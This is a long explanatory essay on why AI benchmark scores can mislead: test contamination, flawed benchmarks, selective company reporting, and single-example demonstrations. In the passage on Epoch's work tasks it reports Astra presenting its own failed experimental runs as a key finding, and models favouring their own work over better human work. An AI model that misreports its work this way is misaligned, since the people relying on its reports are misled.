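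The results on commercial APIs were much worse. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied like an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the right token at only about 1% of positions. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did continue the text, but datasets that they had very probably seen scored close to datasets from 2026. The companies behind the newest models don't state their training cutoffs, so those models might have seen even the 2026 material. Lau and colleagues call the audit exploratory and say that black-box evidence alone can't prove that a company trained on particular data.

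Contamination is also hard to detect in reasoning models. Wang and colleagues tried ten detection methods on models they had deliberately contaminated. Several methods worked at first, but all became less accurate after further training, even though the models kept much of the score they had gained from contamination. In another experiment, most methods did little better than chance from the start. Current detectors' failure to find contamination is therefore only weak evidence that a model is clean.

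### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. A model gets a project's code and a description of a problem in it, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of faulty tests and contamination. It urged other developers to stop as well.

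For the first, engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some hidden tests required specific function names or extra features that the problem descriptions didn't mention. The flawed problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that relied only on the descriptions would be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

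The flaws also helped expose contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an "edit_only" parameter, and the model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added it around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had access to the answers and had 15 turns to elicit them. One automatic judge rated how much each model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not disclosed too much. OpenAI concluded that all three models had been trained on at least some of the problems or solutions.

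The published examples vary in strength. Gemini produced the problem description and the exact fix, including line numbers, from little more than the problem's ID, which is very hard to explain without exposure to the fix. GPT-5.2 was given a hint that nearly described the fix for its problem, but it also supplied a detail that wasn't in the hint. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the fix deleted those lines. They were in the public code before the fix, so the example shows that Claude had memorised part of the project, but not necessarily the solution.

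OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 problems each model recalled, or how many points the recall was worth. Chen and colleagues do report how often models recalled problems. Human experts revealed each problem to the models bit by bit and checked whether the models supplied details not yet revealed. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the problems, and recalled the actual fix or tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is better evidence of leakage, because the 65% figure includes naming the right file, which models can often guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench problems, but also up to 53% of the time for projects outside the benchmark.

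Anthropic kept SWE-bench and tried to correct for leaks. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening the benchmark's problems for signs of memorisation and excluding the flagged ones from the headline scores. That is better than ignoring the issue, but readers have to trust Anthropic's screening.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, after its probing found fewer and milder leaks there, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. The best score on the benchmark's public part had nevertheless risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Such a high score does not necessarily indicate leakage, because some of the broken tasks are too easy, with tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

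### How researchers leaked tests themselves

Rogers warned in 2023 that researchers could leak a test just by using it. To see how often this had happened, Balloccu and colleagues reviewed papers that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between late November 2022 and early October 2023. OpenAI's policy said that it might train on text typed into the ChatGPT website but not on text sent through the API, so the team checked which one each study had used. Of the 255 papers the team found, 212 were relevant, and 90 of those (42%) had used the website. The researchers who used the website had sent OpenAI about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. For more than half of the datasets, they had sent over 95% of the material.

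These figures show what OpenAI could have trained on, but whether it did is unknown. About 94% of the samples came from datasets that the papers used whole, without separating test questions from training examples, so the total is not a count of test questions. The total could be too high, because the team assumed a paper had used all of a dataset when it didn't say how much. It could also be too low, because it leaves out any unpublished experiments.

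Such leaks may be particularly useful to a company, because researchers send the questions with clear instructions and sometimes with the correct answers. They are also hard to filter out, because researchers often reword or shorten the questions. Some of the datasets had never been public, so OpenAI may be the only organisation outside the research teams that has them. Use of the website fell sharply after the API for ChatGPT's model opened in March 2023, but some researchers kept using the website because it was free.

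### Private tests

Benchmarks such as ARC-AGI, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam include questions that are kept private to protect them from web scraping. But the maker of a closed model still receives every question the first time someone tests the model. Testing closed models on GSM1k meant sending questions to the companies, so its makers kept a few back in case the others leaked. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems.

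Companies can promise not to store or train on the questions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that testers then depend on the company not changing its policy and on everyone who handles the questions making no mistakes. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that some benchmark makers test commercial models only on a separate "semi-private" set, so that a leak would not ruin their fully private one.

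Private questions also make a result harder to repeat, because other researchers can't see them. One compromise, used in the FACTS Grounding benchmark, is to publish half of the test. Others can then rerun the public half, and a model that does much better on that half than on the private one was probably trained on the public questions.

Trask and colleagues tried a technical solution in 2026, using sealed hardware that can certify which model is running. Google supplied the secret weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the benchmark organisation MLCommons supplied private questions from its AILuminate safety test. The weights and questions entered a protected area of a server in encrypted form. Each side could check what software was running there and had to approve the code. The evaluators received only overall results.

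The researchers believe this was the first such test of a company's proprietary model on another organisation's private benchmark. The method protects the questions as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude to expose them. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so MLCommons was relying mainly on the chips and on software it could inspect. That still requires much less trust than sending Google the questions in plain text.

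## Company benchmark scores compared with outside tests

Leaked questions are only one reason a company's score may look better than outsiders' results. In four well-known cases between 2023 and 2026, the gap came mainly from the choice of comparison group, the version of the model, or the software around it. Some of the companies' claims were misleading, but most of the numbers were accurate under the conditions the companies chose.

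### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. The score was plausible, but the comparison with other test-takers was misleading.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam, and credited the testing to collaborators at Casetext, a legal software company, and at Stanford. Half of the exam's points come from multiple-choice questions, and the rest from essays and practical writing tasks. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) tried to find out which test-takers the model had beaten. He found that 298 is close to the 90th percentile in figures from the February exam in Illinois. But many people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and they score much lower than test-takers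 in general.

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile on the whole exam | On the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th | Not given |
| July test-takers | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test-takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4's bar exam score is 298 in every row. The people who passed are the relevant group for comparing it with qualified lawyers. Compared with them, GPT-4 was about average overall and did poorly on the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's actual work than multiple-choice questions are.

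Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice part and got the same result as the original testers, confirming half of the score. He trusted the essay score less because the people who marked GPT-4's essays had not followed the exam's official grading procedure. GPT-4 did significantly better on the multiple-choice questions when the prompt included worked examples with the reasoning written out, but changing the temperature made no significant difference.

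OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra has 40 rows of scores and no exam percentiles. It compares Astra with other models instead of with human test-takers. This avoids having to choose a comparison group of people, but it makes the results depend on how fairly OpenAI tested the other models.

### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, original mathematics problems made by the research group Epoch AI. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved just over 25% of them, while every other model had solved less than 2%. The presenter said this result required "aggressive" test-time compute settings. OpenAI had not released o3, so nobody outside the company could repeat the test.

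When the model came out in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%. Chance cannot explain the difference, since the standard error of each score is only two or three points. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more test-time compute. OpenAI's score was also probably based on the 180 problems that existed in November 2024, while Epoch's was based on a later set of 290. The model had changed too. OpenAI said it had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use, and ARC Prize, which had tested the December version, confirmed that the two were different.

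So there were at least four possible causes, and outsiders could not separate them. To measure each one, someone would have had to run the December model in Epoch's harness on Epoch's problems, and only OpenAI had that model. OpenAI's December chart did include a lower figure that roughly matched Epoch's result, as TechCrunch pointed out at the time, but people mostly remembered the 25%.

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch acknowledged this in the FrontierMath paper only on the day OpenAI announced o3, because their agreement had prevented earlier disclosure. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had promised Epoch only verbally that it would not train on them. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, later said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to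 tell its contributors.

Readers in December 2024 needed to know that OpenAI, which announced the record 25% score on FrontierMath, had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the answers. The funding does not show that the score was wrong, and Epoch later published a much lower score for OpenAI's model, which suggests that the funding didn't secure a favourable result. The dispute over the score no longer matters much, because by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 97.6% for Astra on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

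### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's preferences. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the models' ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes.

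When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, enough for second place on LMArena's leaderboard. The announcement said that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version". Meta had optimised this version for conversation, and it was not the one people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and then added the downloadable version, which came 32nd. This check took days because Meta had published that version's weights, whereas outsiders had to wait almost four months to check o3.

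*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. LMArena let some companies test many versions in secret and publish only the rating they liked. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta on the same leaderboard. LMArena replied that any company was welcome to submit more models, so those that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly.

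That reply doesn't address the statistical problem. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The best of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average, just by luck. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of luck by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model, and the ratings differed by 17 points. If the variants differ, the company gains more, because it can also learn what voters like. A fair procedure would be to choose the best variant, discard its votes and start counting again.

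Luck of this size would be far too small to explain a fall from second place to 32nd. The main reason was that Meta had entered a different model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, recalls that Meta denied artificially boosting the scores, and that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" them. LeCun told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Meta's head of generative AI had specifically denied training on test questions, and LeCun's admission does not contradict that. A company can get misleading scores without contamination by picking a different model for each test.

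### GPT-6 Astra's changing scores

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The announcement went online shortly after 2 p.m. New York time, disappeared, and came back later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini compared archived copies for Fortune and found that some numbers kept changing the next day.

| Score | First version | About three hours later | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
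| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The ExploitBench row shows results from OpenAI's own test of whether a model can exploit recent flaws in the Chrome browser. Several of the changes made Astra look better, but others did not. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1%, and another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, rose from 54.5% to 56.4%.

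OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It described the changes as fixes to give the best estimate of what customers would get. It also said the post's temporary disappearance had nothing to do with the scores, though it blamed the disappearance first on a software bug, then on an internet outage, and finally on a reason it could not disclose.

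Noise could plausibly explain the FrontierMath scores. All the percentages fit a test of 41 problems, since 40 correct answers make 97.6%, 36 make 87.8%, and 32 make 78%. Fable 5.1's drop of almost ten points is then a difference of four problems, which could plausibly occur between two runs. On such a small test, a score with a decimal place looks more precise than it is. Noise does not explain why OpenAI replaced one result with another and then changed it back. OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards, according to Forlini, so it may have switched between entries.

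The hallucination rates are harder to judge. Both models' rates fell by two to three points and then returned to exactly their old values, so OpenAI probably switched between two sets of results, perhaps with different settings or grading. A fall from 4.2% to 2% could also be chance if the test was small. Two runs of an unchanged model would differ by at least that much about one time in five on a test of 200 questions, but almost never on a test of 5,000.

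Readers can't do this calculation for the real test, because OpenAI's system card, the technical document that accompanies the model, does not give the number of questions. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the card has "barely any details about the evaluation". They also said that a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions and that this is "better for their marketing". There is little evidence that OpenAI did this to a significant degree. One of Astra's coding scores rose between versions, but only from 57.7% to 57.9%. The missing question count is a stronger reason to criticize OpenAI, since the company could publish it without revealing anything a rival could use.

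OpenAI has given two accounts of Sol's ExploitBench score. It told Forlini that it might go back to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. In a footnote it then added to the post, OpenAI instead treated 5.5% as the artificial figure. It said the test stopped the model after 300 turns, a limit that customers using maximum effort would not face, and that Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. Astra, Sol's successor, scored 39.0%, which is about seven times 5.5% or a little over three times 11.5%. The test has only 20 flaws, and 39.0% of 20 is 7.8, so OpenAI presumably averaged several attempts at each flaw, but the post doesn't say how many.

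Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model, the harness and the grading are still changing. He would like companies to say what they changed whenever they revise a score. OpenAI already does this to some extent in the system card. In its change log entry for 22 September, OpenAI reported that it had revised Astra's HealthBench results to correct a misconfiguration. It did not give the old values, but it disclosed more than it had in the launch post.

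### How two different scores can both be accurate

ARC Prize's tests of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 are unusually helpful because they vary the harness and the reasoning effort separately. The table lists the scores and rounded costs that ARC Prize reported for the four highest effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter (OpenAI's memory features) | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
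|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The effect of effort on Astra's score depends on the harness. Going from medium to maximum effort raises the score by 24 points in the standard harness but makes practically no difference in the adapter. Maximum effort is the cheapest of these four settings in both harnesses because Astra needs fewer moves to finish a game.

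The table also suggests an innocent explanation for another of the changes Forlini found. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which is the adapter result at maximum effort. The published 99.9% is the result at high effort. Since OpenAI reports the best score at any effort, it may only have picked a different cell of the same table. (Even people at ARC Prize did not always give the same figure. According to TNW, its co-founder François Chollet put the standard-harness score at 66% in a post.)

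OpenAI's study of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the harness affects scores so much. The standard version at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and a few short notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of deleting them, Sol scored higher and wrote only a sixth as much text. Its higher score was still about ten points below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

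OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because its products do, which is a convincing reason for someone choosing a model to work with. ARC Prize uses a common harness to treat companies equally, but such a harness isn't neutral either. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it handicaps them more than a model trained to take good notes.

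A model can also have two correct scores on the same benchmark, depending on how many attempts it is allowed. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. For Sol, the figures are 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 96% of them within four. Its actual score was much lower, so most of its failures must have been on tasks that it could hardly ever solve. Readers can work this out only because OpenAI published both scores, for which it deserves some credit.

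Comparisons with rivals involve several such differences at once. OpenAI says in its footnotes that it removed a six-hour time limit for its own models on one hacking test, and that it ran Astra on a coding test with extra instructions to write clean code and avoid unnecessary files. On the same hacking test and one other, it used Anthropic's Mythos model, which has fewer safeguards, in place of Fable. OpenAI says that the time limit had little effect and that it had not optimised the instructions for the coding test. Both statements may be true, and using Mythos probably helped Anthropic, but a reader who sees only the percentages would assume that all the models were tested in the same way.

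### Outside tests that support the company

Outside testers have confirmed many of the companies' claims. ARC Prize, for example, confirmed Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and found that the model used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra came first with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164 and Sol with 162. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index. That record matches the emphasis of OpenAI's launch post, which put mathematics in its opening paragraph.

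In the same post, OpenAI calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, but Astra scored 164 on Epoch's software engineering index, below Fable 5.1's 167. OpenAI's own table also gives reason to doubt the claim. On three of the table's six coding measures, at least one Anthropic model beat Astra, though mostly by less than a point.

Epoch's scores also change. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October Astra's index score had risen from 166 to 169 and Fable 5.1's from 164 to 166, probably because Epoch had added results from more benchmarks. A two-point difference on such an index is small compared with how much a score can move in two months.

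Mantell and Stewart also describe a test that supports OpenAI's claims about computer use. Epoch had models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy card game, by clicking on the screen. Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. A company could truthfully advertise the 98% without mentioning the harder setting. The game is almost ten years old, so Epoch used its 2026 sequel to check for the effect of prior knowledge. Astra won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, so its skill does not seem to come only from prior knowledge of the older game.

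### Benchmark ties and real work

Two models with nearly the same index score can differ a lot in how useful they are. Epoch tested this by giving AI models tasks its own employees do and grading the results by the standards it applies to people.

In the October 2026 round, six models each got 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch then checked the work on each task against a list of requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

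A model can score 65% without being able to do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues explain that the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the important ones. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An employee who handed this in would have to redo the work, however good the rest of the report was.

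By the next round, in November, both companies had released new versions. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's index. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

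Most benchmarks don't test for these weaknesses, because a computer has to mark the answers. It can check whether a number is right or a program passes its tests, but it can't easily check whether a chart is cluttered or an experiment is worth doing. A benchmark index has the same limitation as the benchmarks it combines, so two models can get the same score even if one has better judgement.

Epoch's study also has weaknesses. It used around a dozen tasks with one attempt at each, so luck could account for part of a 17-point gap. The marking depends on one organisation's taste, and another research group might care less about uncluttered charts. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing it makes sense for a test meant to track progress, but it means that the absence of any passing grades is partly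 a result of how Epoch chose the tasks.

Another outside test in November gave a different ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they found it bad at software engineering. Their tasks hardly overlap with Epoch's, so both rankings could be right. A law firm would probably learn more from Kan and colleagues, and a small research group from Epoch. Lee had independently found the same weakness in software engineering in the first Astra.

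## Anecdotes and demonstrations as evidence of capability

Companies also publicise their models with single examples, such as a clever answer, a video or a scientific idea that turned out to be right. These examples resemble medical case reports, in which a doctor describes one patient's recovery. A case report can show that the patient recovered, but readers also need to know what else the patient was taking and how many similar patients did not recover.

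### Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran et al., 2023) describes experiments with an early version of GPT-4. The researchers worked at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and had access to the model before the public did. They asked it to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many primes, to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and to write code that draws a unicorn. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

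"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023) gives two reasons for relying on chosen examples to evaluate GPT-4. The researchers had no access to the full details of the model's training data, so they had to assume that it had seen every public benchmark. They also thought that benchmarks were too narrow to capture the range of things the model could do. So they worked more like psychologists, inventing new tasks and following up on the answers. They acknowledged that this approach was subjective and informal, and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation.

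Inventing new questions is a sensible response to secret training data. For example, the researchers checked whether GPT-4 had copied its code for drawing a unicorn by deleting the horn from the code and asking the model to put it back. But people who can't search the training data may misjudge what is new. One of the paper's examples of common sense was a version of an old puzzle about not leaving a predator alone with its prey, which GPT-4 could easily have memorized.

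The paper gives no overall success rate, though the researchers could have measured one without access to the secret training data by writing 100 new questions in advance and publishing every answer. They described some failures, including mistakes in arithmetic and planning, but readers can't tell how typical the successes were.

Outside researchers could not repeat the experiments either, because OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 further before releasing it. The model also changed during the study. The researchers asked it to draw a unicorn three times over about a month, and the drawings improved. Someone who later got a worse unicorn from the public version could not know whether the researchers had been lucky or had used a version of the model that was better at drawing.

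Some experts considered the paper an opportunistic attempt to make big claims about a poorly understood technology, according to a news report republished by the Genetic Literacy Project (2023). OnMSFT, summarising the New York Times, reports that Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University saw it as an example of companies using research papers for publicity. The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubted that humanlike text was evidence of humanlike reasoning. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI who is quoted in lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), called the paper a press release "masquerading as science" and asked whether a calculator also counted as an early and incomplete AGI. Marcus has a point, since "early" and "incomplete" set no minimum that a system could fail to reach.

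The examples in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" show only that an unreleased version of GPT-4 did each task at least once, which was news in 2023. Much stronger models have since made most of the examples look ordinary, so the researchers were probably right that something important was happening. But later progress doesn't show how often GPT-4 succeeded.

### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023, Google published a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". A person draws, gestures and hides objects while a voice, apparently Gemini's, comments on them. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, the video gave the impression that the model was responding to speech and video in real time. In a note under the video, Google disclosed that it had sped up the responses, but not that the model had received no speech or video. Google confirmed to Bloomberg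 columnist Parmy Olson that it had used still images and typed prompts, Deseret News (2023) reported.

Google had explained this on the day of the launch, in a separate blog post with the actual prompts. In *How it's Made*, Chen (2023) first shows Gemini a single photo of a fist, which it describes as someone knocking on a door. Gemini recognises rock, paper, scissors when it gets three photos together and the typed hint "it's a game". For a trick with a ball and three cups, Chen's prompt sets out a notation for the ball's position and works through two swaps before asking Gemini about a third. Chen admits that Gemini sometimes gets this wrong, especially when the person swaps two empty cups.

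According to Fortune (2023), Google vice president Sissie Hsiao defended the video as "completely real", saying that the prompts and responses were real and Google had only shortened them. But even if every response was genuine, viewers would have misunderstood what the model was responding to. The blog post is evidence that Gemini could interpret a few well-chosen photos with some help, whereas the video seemed to show it following live events, which is much harder. Google and OpenAI have since released assistants that talk about live video, but that doesn't make the 2023 video a fair demonstration.

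### The co-scientist and the stolen tails

In early 2025, Google announced its AI co-scientist, a system in which several Gemini agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Its most famous success concerned cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They spread much like phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. A cf-PICI makes its own heads but no tails, yet José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London kept finding identical cf-PICIs in different species.

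After years of work, the team discovered that the heads leave the cell without tails and then pick up loose tails from various phages, which let them enter different species. While applying for a patent, the team kept this finding secret and put the question to the co-scientist. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, and the top one was that the heads interact with the tails of diverse phages. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* is typical of the headlines.

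The researchers had given the system their own 2023 paper on how these elements steal phage tails, which the headlines left out. Kowatek's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*, a repost of a New Scientist article, explains that the researchers believed at the time that the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. Penadés told New Scientist that everything was already published, "but in different bits", and that the system had put them together.

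The earlier work already contained the idea of tail-stealing, and biologists had long known that the tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter. The co-scientist connected the two by suggesting that an element found in many species might use many kinds of tail. The researchers had missed this because they assumed that particles leaving a cell already had tails.

The co-scientist did not work out how or when the heads and tails meet. In an interview republished in The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés said he asked it about this in a second round and the reply was "crap". It also didn't propose the loose tails outside the cell, which were the clearest advance on the 2023 paper. It did suggest studying two proteins that turned out to control which tails fit.

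This is still an impressive piece of reasoning for a machine in early 2025, and having it years earlier could have helped the team. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) goes further and says the insight would have saved them years. That is less certain, because they would have had five hypotheses, little reason besides the system's ranking to start with the right one, and all the experiments still to do.

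Costa had first asked the system about an unsolved problem, how bacteria start passing DNA directly to each other. The system gave five hypotheses that would have taken months to test, so Penadés suggested a question whose answer the team already knew. This made checking fast, but Penadés also called the question the perfect test because all the necessary pieces were available, and said that both the team and Google had been lucky. The case therefore provides little evidence of how often the system's top hypothesis is right on an unanswered question.

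Later accounts make the help the system received sound smaller than it was. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) write in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, a Nature paper co-authored by Penadés and Costa, that the system had "only minimal background information". The background information was short, a one-page document and two papers, but one of those papers described the tail-stealing.

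Google's other prominent example, on liver scarring, also drew complaints that the ideas weren't new. The co-scientist suggested three types of drug, and two worked in tests on lab-grown miniature livers. Gary Peltz, the Stanford researcher who ran the tests, had picked two drug targets himself, and neither worked. One outside expert objected that the system's drugs were already well known to reduce scarring. *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Peltz searched the literature for one of them, vorinostat, and found only two studies that had directly tested it for liver scarring, so the idea had been neglected but wasn't new. The comparison with Peltz's own choices is also weak evidence. If two of the five choices were going to work regardless of who picked them, both would be among the system's three by chance 30% of the time.

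### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, Mark Sellke of OpenAI and Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University used GPT-5 to search for existing solutions to problems marked open.

The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke posted about ten problems that were "listed as open" and partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

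Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom didn't know about, and "open" on the website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI employees who had spread the claim apologised.

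"Found solutions" can mean finding existing solutions in the literature or working out new ones. The Decoder criticises Sébastien Bubeck, first author on the Sparks paper, who had since moved to OpenAI, for using the phrase although he knew what GPT-5 had done. Weil's "previously unsolved" wrongly implied that GPT-5 had worked the solutions out. Outsiders could correct this quickly, without needing to know anything about GPT-5's training, because the solutions were in published papers and Bloom knew what his own labels meant.

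The literature search was a real achievement. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, describe several of the finds:

- Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, too many for a person to check quickly. People had discussed the problem on the website's forum, but GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first query, from a screenshot.
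- The solution to Problem 515 follows from a more general theorem in a paper that uses different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem.
- The solution to Problem 1043 was in a side remark that even a published review of the paper had overlooked. Most of the underlying work was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated.
- For a partial result on Problem 750, GPT-5 found a paper on a slightly different question and supplied the short missing step itself.

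An ordinary search engine would have struggled with most of these. Sellke and Sawhney saw no invented references, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress. Bloom himself called GPT-5's ability to search the literature "already useful and impressive enough". He and the mathematician Terence Tao have since begun posting failed AI searches on the website, as mild evidence that a problem really is open.

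### Checks for a single example

A reader can ask five questions about any such example: who chose it, how many examples were tried, what help the model had, whether the answer was already published, and whether others can run the same model. These questions have unusually good answers for another experiment in the same collection.

Bubeck tested GPT-5 Pro on a recent paper about gradient descent, a method of finding the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The paper is on how large the steps can be without any step bringing a bigger improvement than the one before. Its first version proved that this condition holds for step sizes up to 1/L, where L measures how quickly the function's slope can change, and that it can fail above 1.75/L. A later version proved that 1.75/L is the exact limit. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked for a better result. After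 about 17 minutes, it produced a proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L, which Bubeck checked and found correct.

| Question | What Bubeck reports | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
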